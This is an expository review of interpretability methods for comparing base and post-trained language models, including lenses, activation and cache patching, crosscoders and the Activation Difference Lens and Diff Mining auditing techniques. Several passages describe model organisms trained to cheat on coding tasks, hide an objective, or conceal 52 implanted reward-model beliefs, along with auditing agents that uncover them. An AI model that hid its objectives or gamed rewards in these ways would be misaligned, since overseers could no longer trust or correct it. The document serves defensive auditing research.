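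Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyzed the derivatives and found that most of the effect on later positions falls on a few nearby ones. Averaging also makes the lens favor directions whose effect is consistent, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. A direction that post-training made important in only one kind of conversation could therefore largely cancel out in the average.

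Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can also show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. They report that the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they don't know whether the model or the lens is responsible. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a refinement, the J++ lens, that averages the derivatives separately over eight groups of similar vectors and gives little or negative weight to groups with incoherent readouts.

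### Reading one model through another's lens

The logit lens needs no fitting, but a tuned or Jacobian lens is specific to one model's layers. If each model has its own lens, a difference between their readouts can come from the vectors or from the lenses. Using one model's lens for both removes that ambiguity, but the readout of the other model may be wrong.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens trained on a base model also works on a fine-tuned version, using LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model tuned from it. They applied the maps trained on LLaMA to Vicuna, followed by Vicuna's own unembedding, and compared the results with those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses matched Vicuna's final predictions about equally well. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than the Vicuna lens was. They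 concluded that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses.

An error of 0.3 bits per byte matters when comparing models. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so the error is about 0.8 nats per token at the worst layer. That is nearly ten times the average change that Huan and colleagues measured on mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, so a lens error of this size could hide such a change or create a false one. Vicuna was also a light fine-tune by current standards, with no reinforcement learning.

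Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, took a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B and checked it on the base model and on the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, the final stage. The replayed text came from written additions, in steps such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". Dalton chose 30 of these steps and used the lens to read layer 23 of 32 just before the carried digit and just before the result.

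After applying the lens matrix, Dalton converted the vector into token scores twice, once with each checkpoint's own normalization and unembedding and once with the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the token that came next in the text.

| Position and output layer used | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit, checkpoint's own | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
| Before the carried digit, base model's | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
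| Before the result, checkpoint's own | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result, base model's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the base model's output layer, the carried digit ranks near the top of the predictions at layer 23 in every checkpoint. Using only each checkpoint's own output layer would wrongly suggest that post-training had removed the digit from that layer. The mismatch is severe at one position and almost absent a few tokens later, so a check that averages over all tokens, like the one on Vicuna, could easily miss it.

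Dalton used the base model's output layer for the other comparisons, because the lens was fitted with it and it stays the same across checkpoints. This is reasonable, but a good rank for the next token doesn't prove that the readout is accurate. The 30 steps are also not typical, since Dalton selected them for their strong influence on later text.

Two of Dalton's examples show how far a Jacobian-lens readout can be from a next-token prediction. In "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the readout's top five tokens before the 1 were all variants of "carry", the word after it, while the 1 itself ranked 82nd. In "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the readout before the result gave 14, the sum without the carried 1, a higher probability than 15 in every checkpoint. The probabilities of 14 and 15 were 0.368 and 0.075 in the base model's readout, and 0.030 and 0.012 in the final model's.

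Fitting a lens for each model with the same procedure removes one source of difference. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does this for three models, using the same 1,000 prompts. Each lens still reflects its own model's later layers, so readouts can differ because of the vectors or because of those layers. Reading both models' vectors through both lenses would help separate the two effects. If the readout changes with the vector under either lens, the vector has changed in a way that matters. If it changes mainly with the lens, post-training has altered what the later layers do with a similar vector.

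### Reactions to the user's message

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens in the same way to a production model and its base. They used prompts to which the two models respond similarly, so comparing the responses would have revealed little.

In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. The researchers applied the lens at the word "is" in the remark about the pain, well before the reply begins. The post-trained model's top tokens included "safe" and "safely" at a dose of 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" at 8,000 mg. The base model's top tokens were "pain", "now" and "feels" at either dose.

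Nine prompts about practical matters that mentioned a death in passing gave a similar result. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both models during the reply. In the post-trained model, they more often ranked near the top while it was processing the user's message.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict what the user will write next, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare the reply. If so, the large divergence at the first response token may partly reflect computation done many tokens earlier, which a profile of divergence over response positions cannot show.

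Other tests looked for signs that the post-trained model tracks its own behavior:

| Situation | Readout in the post-trained model | Readout in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays a character other than Claude | "disclaimer" and "fictional" often rank high as the reply begins | Neither ever ranks high |
| The researchers write the start of the reply so that it picks the option the model disprefers | "BUT" appears strongly | "BUT" is much weaker |
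| The prompt says not to think about a concept while copying a sentence | Words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials, "damn" in 82% | 17% and 30% |

In the second test, the model went on to argue for its dispreferred option 88% of the time, so the "BUT" almost never showed in the text. The third test is the hardest to interpret, because both models failed to keep the concept out of their readouts. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model registers the failure, but they acknowledge that the instruction itself might produce the same words. All of these tests rely on small sets of prompts and on words chosen by the researchers, and Dalton's result is a reason to check such readouts with more than one output layer.

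A lens can also track a change across the stages of training. Gurnee and colleagues compared lens readouts from four checkpoints of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They used 40 coding prompts and forced each reply to begin with "I". Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were essentially absent from the original model's readouts but common after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. These words became more frequent after reinforcement learning on code and less frequent after safety training. In a different model, trained to hide an objective, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies, where the logit lens showed neither.

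### How late the prediction settles

Another way to compare models is to measure how early in its layers each one reaches its own final prediction. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final layer's, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell\,\|\,p_L)$, in six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Since both distributions come from the same model, this avoids comparing one model's readout with another's.

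The tuned models' intermediate predictions stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network. More confident final predictions could alone cause this, because an uncertain early prediction is further from a sharp distribution than from a flat one. Zhou therefore matched positions where the two models' final predictions had similar confidence and entropy. In the late layers, the tuned models were still further from their final predictions, by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens. In a separate check that does not use the final distribution, the tuned models' top token changed about 0.2 more times on average in the remaining layers.

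The chat template and the choice of text account for much of the effect. Zhou ran the tuned models' responses through the base and tuned versions of four models. The gap was 1.18 nats when the tuned model received its chat template and the base model received plain text. It fell to 0.55 nats when both received plain text, so more than half of the gap came from the template.

When Zhou replayed the base models' text instead and matched the final predictions, the gap fell almost to zero, at 0.025 nats with the template (95% interval −0.18 to 0.23) and 0.012 without. Zhou gives this test less weight because the matching was imperfect, but it still suggests that late settling may be specific to the kind of text a tuned model writes, rather than to how it processes language in general.

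### Web text and instructions

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compare layers by which texts have similar activations. They run the same texts through each model and record the residual stream at the last token of each text. For each text, they find the ten others with the most similar vectors at each layer. The similarity of two layers is the average share of these neighbors that they have in common. The method compares lists of texts, so it doesn't require a lens to convert either model's activations into tokens.

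For Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, corresponding layers were similar at every depth on web text. On prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, the late layers were much less similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers parse the input in much the same way before and after tuning. Another possibility they raise is that the developers trained only the late layers.

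The two models are also most likely to differ at the last token of an instruction, because only the tuned model reliably starts an answer next, and the late layers are closest to that prediction. The web texts have no comparable point. The method would also tend to miss a small shift that moved every text's vector by the same amount, because each text's neighbors would stay nearly the same. Agreement on web text therefore does not show that fine-tuning left the activations there unchanged. Other methods look for such changes by applying a lens to the difference between the two models' activations.

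The largest changes sometimes appear in early layers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) that lead Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version to agree with a user. The late heads had nearly the same effects in both models, with a correlation of 0.96. The effects of the early heads differed more, with a correlation of 0.68, and the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

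## Tracing a changed token to earlier layers and positions

A lens can show the layer where a changed prediction becomes readable, but the change may start in earlier layers or at earlier tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives an example within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a user suggests a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the logit lens at the last token of the prompt barely distinguishes the four options until layer 16, when the user's option starts to score higher than the others. The researchers also copied the last token's vector, one layer at a time, from a run without the user's opinion into the run with it. Copying at early layers changed nothing, because later layers could still bring in the opinion from the user's message. Copying began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. So the opinion had reached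 the last token several layers before the lens could show it.

Researchers call this technique activation patching. To study post-training, they keep the text the same and copy internal states between two models instead of between two prompts.

### Crossing early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou tests whether a tuned model's late layers produce their effect alone or need the states that its early layers compute. The base and tuned models continue the same prompt under greedy decoding until their top tokens first differ. Let $t^+$ be the tuned model's token at that position and $t^-$ the base model's. Zhou splits both models about 60% of the way through their layers and runs all four combinations of early layers $U$ and late layers $L$. Each combination gives a margin:

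$$Y(U,L)=\ell(t^+)-\ell(t^-)$$

Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's changes this margin by

$$\Delta_{\text{base}}=Y(U_{\text{base}},L_{\text{tuned}})-Y(U_{\text{base}},L_{\text{base}})$$

on the base model's states, and by

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}}=Y(U_{\text{tuned}},L_{\text{tuned}})-Y(U_{\text{tuned}},L_{\text{base}})$$

on the tuned model's. The interaction is $C=\Delta_{\text{tuned}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}$. It is zero if the tuned late layers have the same effect on either model's states, and positive if they have more effect on states from their own early layers. All four combinations use the same output layer, so a difference between output layers can't create an interaction.

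Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers increased the logit margin of the tuned model's token over the base model's token by 0.76 on base states and 2.44 on tuned states. These increases multiply the odds of the tuned model's token over the base model's by roughly 2 and more than 11, respectively. Someone who swapped late layers only within the tuned model would measure 2.44 and might attribute all of it to the late layers, although less than a third of that effect remains on the base model's states.

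The average interaction was 1.68, and it was positive at every boundary where Zhou split the models, from 40% of the depth to just before the final layer. At randomly chosen later disagreements, it was 56% as large as at the first disagreement.

The interaction is also symmetric. Rearranging its terms gives the extra effect of the tuned early layers when the tuned late layers follow them, so a positive value shows that the two halves work better together, but not which half depends on the other. General sharpening could also contribute. If the tuned late layers only doubled every margin, from −1 to −2 on base states and from 1 to 2 on tuned states, the interaction would be 2 without any new computation. But doubling would lower the margin on base states, and Zhou found that the tuned late layers raise it on average. Doubling would also leave the top token unchanged, whereas the tuned late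 layers moved the tuned model's token into first place in 22% of cases on base states and 51% on tuned states.

### Same base model, different dependence

A large change in the late layers doesn't always need matching early layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits on the base model's states and 3.28 on its own, leaving an interaction of −0.15 that is indistinguishable from zero. Zhou also compared seven models tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts of many kinds:

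| Model tuned from Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 2.20 |

Further training alone does not produce an interaction. Two models that Zhou trained further on code and on biomedical text had interactions near zero on these prompts, although both had become better at predicting text in their field. The released models differ in data, method and amount of training, so the table can't show which of these matters.

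Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Two fine-tunes were trained on the same responses to the same problems, written as plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. The prompts specified the format in ordinary words for one fine-tune and with a meaningless code such as "::DAX::" for the other. Both used the right format at least 99.8% of the time. The interaction was 5.56 logits higher with codes than with ordinary words for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits higher for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher with codes in all six pairs of training runs.

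A plausible explanation is that the base model already recognizes a request for JSON, but its early layers must be trained to interpret a new code. However, the finding concerns the difference between the two fine-tunes, not the sign of the interaction in either one. In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction was negative even with codes. When Zhou measured only the correct token's logit, without subtracting a competing token's, the difference for Qwen fell to 2.15.

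Zhou limits the claim to next-token predictions at selected positions. The hybrid models did not generate their own responses, and the GSM8K test that forced a single token used the ordinary tuned model. The controlled experiment covers two base models and one simple task, but it shows that two fine-tunes can learn identical responses while their layers contribute differently. Comparing their outputs could easily miss this difference.

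### Exchanging states at selected positions

Zhou's hybrids exchange the states at every position of the text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanges them at only some positions to find where along the prompt a change lies. The prompt gives a German text, asks whether a human or an AI wrote it, and ends with "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). The procedure has three steps:

1. Run one model on the prompt and store its residual stream after a chosen layer.
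2. Run the other model on the same prompt, replacing its residual stream after that layer with the stored one, but only at selected positions, such as those of the text or those after it.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers.

The score is the sensitivity $d'$, which is zero at chance and positive if the model tends to rate AI texts as more AI-like than human ones. At 0.43, the model ranks a random AI text above a random human text about 62% of the time. SFT lowered the score on textbook summaries for both Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The table shows results from exchanging states at layer 16 of 32, except that the text-state ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 layers tested.

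| Model receiving the states | Unchanged | With the other model's text states | With the other model's states after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 2, SFT | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |

By the middle of the network, almost all of the difference between the models is at the positions after the text, which include the question and the answer cue. In a test on short chat messages, using SFT states at the question's tokens moved the Apertus base model from −0.23 to −0.46, and using them at all positions after the text moved it to −0.75. More than half of the change therefore came from the cue.

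SFT may still have changed how the model processes the text. By layer 16, attention has already moved information from the text to later positions, so replacing the text's states at that layer doesn't remove it. Below layer 14, Apertus's text states carried part of the difference, while OLMo 2's carried none at any layer.

Laubrock also built hybrids from the two models' weights. The Apertus hybrid with its first 8 layers from the SFT model and the other 24 from the base model scored −0.50, well below the SFT model's own −0.04. The early layers' weights were therefore enough to remove the model's ability to tell the texts apart. But the size of such effects means little, because all of these scores are close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

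A second task has much clearer scores. The models judged whether negated statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the internal states of both base models without error, yet their own answers scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. SFT raised these to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest possible score. The next table shows how much of OLMo 2's improvement the base model gained from the SFT model's states at one layer:

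| Layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Each figure comes from a separate exchange, so the rows need not add up to 100%. The improvement is mostly in the statement's states at layer 12 and has moved to the later positions by layer 16. Testing only layer 16 would suggest that SFT had mainly changed how OLMo 2 answers, when it had also changed how the model represents a negated statement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the model did not need to know the task while reading the statement. In Apertus, the statement's states never accounted for more than 23% of the improvement.

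Laubrock cautions that an exchange shows where the difference is at one layer but doesn't identify the computation that produced it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to the source by copying weights instead of states. They copy the weights of single attention heads or neurons from a tuned model into its base, then check whether this restores an internal direction associated with following an instruction. Their candidate sources are in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers collect and route the signal, and later components turn it into output. A middle-layer head can therefore look important in activation patching even if training barely changed its own weights.

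### Template tokens

The tokens between a user's message and the reply are usually the chat template's markers. In a standard transformer, information from earlier tokens reaches later ones only through two vectors per token and layer, the key and the value, which inference software stores in a KV cache. Replacing one model's prompt cache with the other's makes the first model continue from the second's processing of the prompt.

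*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) swapped caches between three instruction-tuned models and versions of them fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 narrow tasks. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests usually appeared in the original model when it received the fine-tuned model's cache, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it received the original model's cache. Skills such as extracting records as JSON mostly did not transfer, because they depended on the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer.

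Training on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model gave such answers in 7.2% of its responses, and the original model never did. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the response, it gave harmful answers in 4.8% of its responses.

Much of the effect came from the system prompt and the template's markers, especially the last token before the reply. Loos and Eberle point out that these tokens are the same in every training example, which gives training a consistent place to attach a behavior. The fine-tunes seemed to rely less on the cache when training used a higher learning rate or could change all the weights, so these results may not apply to full-scale post-training. But they support Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that a tuned model can prepare its reply before it starts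 writing.

### Features of a chat model

Patching whole vectors shows where a difference is but not what it represents. A crosscoder describes the two models' vectors at the same layer and position with a shared list of features. Each feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ for the text so far and a separate direction in each model:

$$h_{\text{base}}\approx b_{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h_{\text{chat}}\approx b_{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

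The constants $b$ are the same for every text, and training keeps most strengths at zero. A feature whose base direction has almost no length looks specific to the chat model.

A feature can appear to be chat-only even when the base model uses it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen because the usual penalty on the lengths of the directions shrinks the feature's base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also describe the same concept with other features in the base model. Most of the apparently chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were artifacts of this kind. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text during training largely solved the problem. The remaining chat-only features responded to things like harmful requests, false claims by the user, and questions about the model's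 own experiences.

To test whether the features affect predictions, Minder and colleagues added their chat directions to the base model's vectors at layer 13 and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence from this hybrid's prediction to the chat model's, and compared it with the divergence when they added no features. All features together removed 78% of the divergence over nine early tokens and 59% over full responses, so they explain the start of a reply better than the rest. Among the features ranked most specific to chat, the top half removed 50% over the early tokens and the bottom half only 6%. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's vector that the crosscoder failed to describe removed slightly more of the divergence than the features did.

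About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's vectors at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the features. The early-token figures exclude the first response token because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, so patching at that template token would match the prediction almost automatically.

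These percentages cover only the change that the first 13 layers make, because every comparison uses the chat model's own later layers. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned in chat tuning from an old one that has become active in new situations.

### From a high-divergence position to a feature

A divergence profile can help choose which features to examine. One method trains a sparse autoencoder on the activation difference, the tuned model's residual stream minus the base model's, so that each feature is a direction in which the two models differ. The researcher then picks a position with high KL divergence and calculates how fast the divergence would change if a little of each direction $v$ were added to the base model's vector $h$:

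$$a(v)=\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid h+\lambda v)\,\|\,p_{\text{post}}\big)\right|_{\lambda=0}$$

The most negative value marks the direction that would bring the base model toward the tuned model fastest, at least at first.

The worked example with "Sure", "To" and "I" shows that the direction that lowers the divergence fastest at first may not lower it most at larger strengths. The KL divergence from base to post-trained model was 1.07 nats. Suppose that one direction raises only the logit of "Sure" and another lowers only the logit of "I". Their attributions are −0.19 and −0.31, so the method would select the second. But lowering "I" cannot bring the divergence below about 0.90 nats, while raising "Sure" far enough brings it under 0.04. The base model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.05, so a small increase in its logit barely changes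 the distribution. Because this problem arises at positions where post-training promoted an unlikely token, it is safer to add the leading candidates at realistic strengths and measure the divergence again.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Du and colleagues used activation patching to test whether post-training moves the places where a model processes facts. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied the true statement's vector into the false one at one token and layer at a time. They counted a place as a storage location if the copied vector moved the model's judgment toward "TRUE". In both Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, the storage locations were mainly at the subject, the object and the last token. The two models' maps of these effects correlated at 0.98 to almost 1 on seven sets of statements.

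These correlations make the maps look more precise than they are, because all effects in the lower half of the range were set to zero before the comparison. "Storage" is also too strong a term for a place where patching changes the answer, because the weights that supply the fact may be in earlier layers.

The base model's vectors almost always worked when transferred to the tuned model, but the tuned model's vectors often failed in the base model, a difference that the maps did not show. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. The asymmetry is not a general rule, because the tuned model's vectors also worked in the base model for OLMo 2 on negated statements.

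Post-training also changes a model's internal direction for refusal more than its direction for truth. A direction that separates true from false statements in the base model worked about as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own truth direction. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the tuned Llama only reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 95%, while removing the tuned model's own refusal direction reduced them to 1%.

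Later stages of post-training may leave some computations unchanged. Dalton studied written additions and exchanged states between the SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B just before the steps that use a carried digit. He found no sign that the later training had changed how the model encodes the carry. The test covered only 15 pairs of problems and two late layers, so it could have missed a change spread over more tokens or layers.

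## Identifying a fine-tune's subject from unrelated text

Tracing a change to a layer or feature requires text on which the base and fine-tuned models behave differently, and an auditor who doesn't know the fine-tune's subject may not have any. This is less of a problem when the fine-tune is narrow. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes also processes web pages on other subjects differently from its base model, and the difference suggests that the fine-tune was about cakes.

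*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) shows that unrelated text can reveal a fine-tune's subject. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference in activations between the base and fine-tuned models over many ordinary texts, then converts the average into words.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The method runs 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus through both models. At the middle layer, it averages the activation difference at each of the first five tokens over all the texts:

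$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x^{(n)})-h^{\text{base}}_j(x^{(n)})\right)$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$th text and $j$ is the token's place in it. The result is five vectors, one for each place.

The difference on a single text combines a part specific to that text with any shift common to all texts. If the text-specific parts are unrelated, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them about a hundredfold. A constant shift one tenth as long as a typical text-specific part would be hard to see in any one text, but in the average it would be about ten times as long as what remains of the text-specific parts.

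These five tokens are the start of a web text, whereas the safety studies looked at the first tokens of a response. A fine-tune could leave a strong trace at the start of web texts without changing how the model begins its answers. Minder and colleagues also found the trace up to 128 tokens into the text, although later positions generally carried less information.

Petrowitsch and colleagues read the five vectors with both the logit lens and the base model's Jacobian lens. A third method, Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's own later layers to decode a vector. Its prompt repeats each item, as in "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". At the question mark, the researcher replaces the model's internal vector with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue the pattern, so the tokens it predicts next are often words for what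 the inserted vector represents.

The example words can leak into the predictions, so Minder and colleagues use three such prompts and keep only tokens that rank fairly high in all of them. They also try 30 scaling factors and have a language model choose the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

The vectors can also steer the fine-tuned model. The researchers added a multiple of one vector at every position while the model answered an unrelated request, using the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When they asked a model that had learned to express a love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

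They tested 33 fine-tunes of seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These fine-tunes are model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property.

| Training data | Models | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 | One of five sets of false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Harmful advice on one subject | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and misaligned behavior more generally |
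| Sequences of numbers | 1 | A love of cats |
| A word-guessing game | 6 | To give hints about a secret word |

The cat-loving model is the most striking case, because its training data contained only numbers generated by another cat-loving model. Even so, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among Patchscope's top ten tokens.

To score the readouts, Minder and colleagues gave a language model a description of each fine-tune and asked it which of the top 20 tokens were relevant. At the best position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. Choosing the best position raises the scores somewhat, but the researchers scored the average activations of the base and fine-tuned models in the same way, and those gave far fewer relevant tokens than the difference between the two. Two other language models marked fewer tokens as relevant but also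 ranked the difference first.

### Auditing agents with the readout

A list of tokens is useful to an auditor only if it leads to a correct description of the fine-tune. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the readouts to an agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 requests. The agent could test its hypotheses by sending prompts to both models. The comparison agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but no readouts.

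Another language model graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a 2 required naming only the rough topic, such as baking. A 4 required stating about a quarter of the facts in general terms, or at least a tenth of them exactly.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 with readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
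| GPT-5 without readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with readouts | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat without readouts | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With GPT-5, the readouts more than doubled how often the agent identified the broad objective and made it 30 times as likely to find specific details. The factor of 30 is uncertain, though, because the agent found specific details only 1% of the time without the readouts. That is less than one of the 33 models, so the percentage is presumably of individual runs. With five runs per model, it would represent one or two successes out of 165. For GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent, the factor was 10. Both agents still did much better with the readouts and few prompts than with many prompts and no readouts.

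How much the readouts help depends on whether a behavior shows in ordinary conversation. Agents without readouts did well on the word-guessing models, which openly play the game when someone talks to them. The agent with readouts identified the love of cats without sending any prompts.

However, access to a model's internals doesn't always help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used an auditing agent to look for racial, gender and age biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. The agent found racial biases most often and age biases least often. All three methods that used the models' internals helped it find racial biases, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding age biases.

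### Diff Mining

Minder and colleagues also applied their lens to other layers. Steering worked best at the middle layer, but the decoded tokens were most relevant at the last one, where the activation difference is only a step away from a difference in logits. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, starts from the logits and doesn't need the models' internals. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

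1. Run the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts through both models. This gives 30,000 contexts, each consisting of a text up to one of those tokens.
2. In each context $x$, compute the logit difference for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$.
3. List the $K=100$ tokens with the largest differences in that context.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and report the 100 most frequent.

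Log-probabilities work as well as logits because, in any given context, the two differ by the same amount for every token, so the ranking doesn't change.

A list of 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include any given token about 0.07% of the time. For a model trained on the false cake facts, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% of the lists and "Precision" in 12.2%. For the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared in 11.7%. For a model that had learned to hide the word "smile", "selfies" appeared in 51.8% and "emojis" in 42.7%.

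The method can detect changes too small to notice in generated text. In the cake model, the logit of "cake" rose by 2.94 on average and that of "Applied" by 0.67, so the odds of "cake" against "Applied" rose about tenfold. Suppose the probability of "cake" on a page about tax law rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model would still almost never write "cake" there, but the change in the word's logit would be easy to measure.

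Counting is also more reliable than averaging. Kocher and colleagues found that ranking tokens by mean or median logit difference gave noisy results or none. A few extreme contexts can dominate a mean, but each adds at most one to a token's count. Counting does need enough contexts, and it gave good results with about ten or more tokens per text and at least a few hundred texts.

The most frequent tokens can reflect the form of the training texts as much as their subject. Many of the synthetic cake documents imitate professional courses, including a "precision and technique seminar", which explains why "Technique" and "professionalism" rank high. An auditor could easily mistake these words for evidence of the fine-tune's purpose.

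Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on the cake documents either alone or mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better descriptions from the agent. But they used only the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. The comparison also covers only one subject and one model, and it can't separate the benefit of counting from the benefit of using more positions and the models' final outputs.

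### Implanted biases and the choice of text

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted beliefs about reward models. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" appeared in 60.6% of the resulting token lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 14.9%, "chocolate" in 12.5% and "atomic" in 11.5%.

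Finding a related token is much easier than finding the belief. "Kotlin" identifies the right language, but not the belief that reward models penalize one of its features. Kocher and colleagues also matched tokens to beliefs already knowing the full list, and the 52 beliefs cover so many everyday subjects that "math", "iron" and "population" each match one. Matching the tokens from an unrelated fine-tune to the same list would show how many matches to expect by chance.

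The top tokens suggested different beliefs on other kinds of text. On multilingual text, they included "color", "verde" and "gold", which fit a belief that reward models favor Spanish answers containing a color word. On GSM8K's math problems, they included "odds" and "probability", which fit a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Web text is a reasonable place to start, but it may reveal little about a belief that depends on the language or type of task.

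### Separating several subjects

If a fine-tune covers two subjects, their tokens end up in one list. Kocher and colleagues separate them with nonnegative matrix factorization. They build a matrix $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, keep the largest positive logit differences in each row, and set all other entries to zero. They then look for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

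$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ describes a topic by giving a weight to every token, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic in one context. A small invented example has three contexts and the tokens "cake", "culinary", "Script" and "Code":

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\2&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

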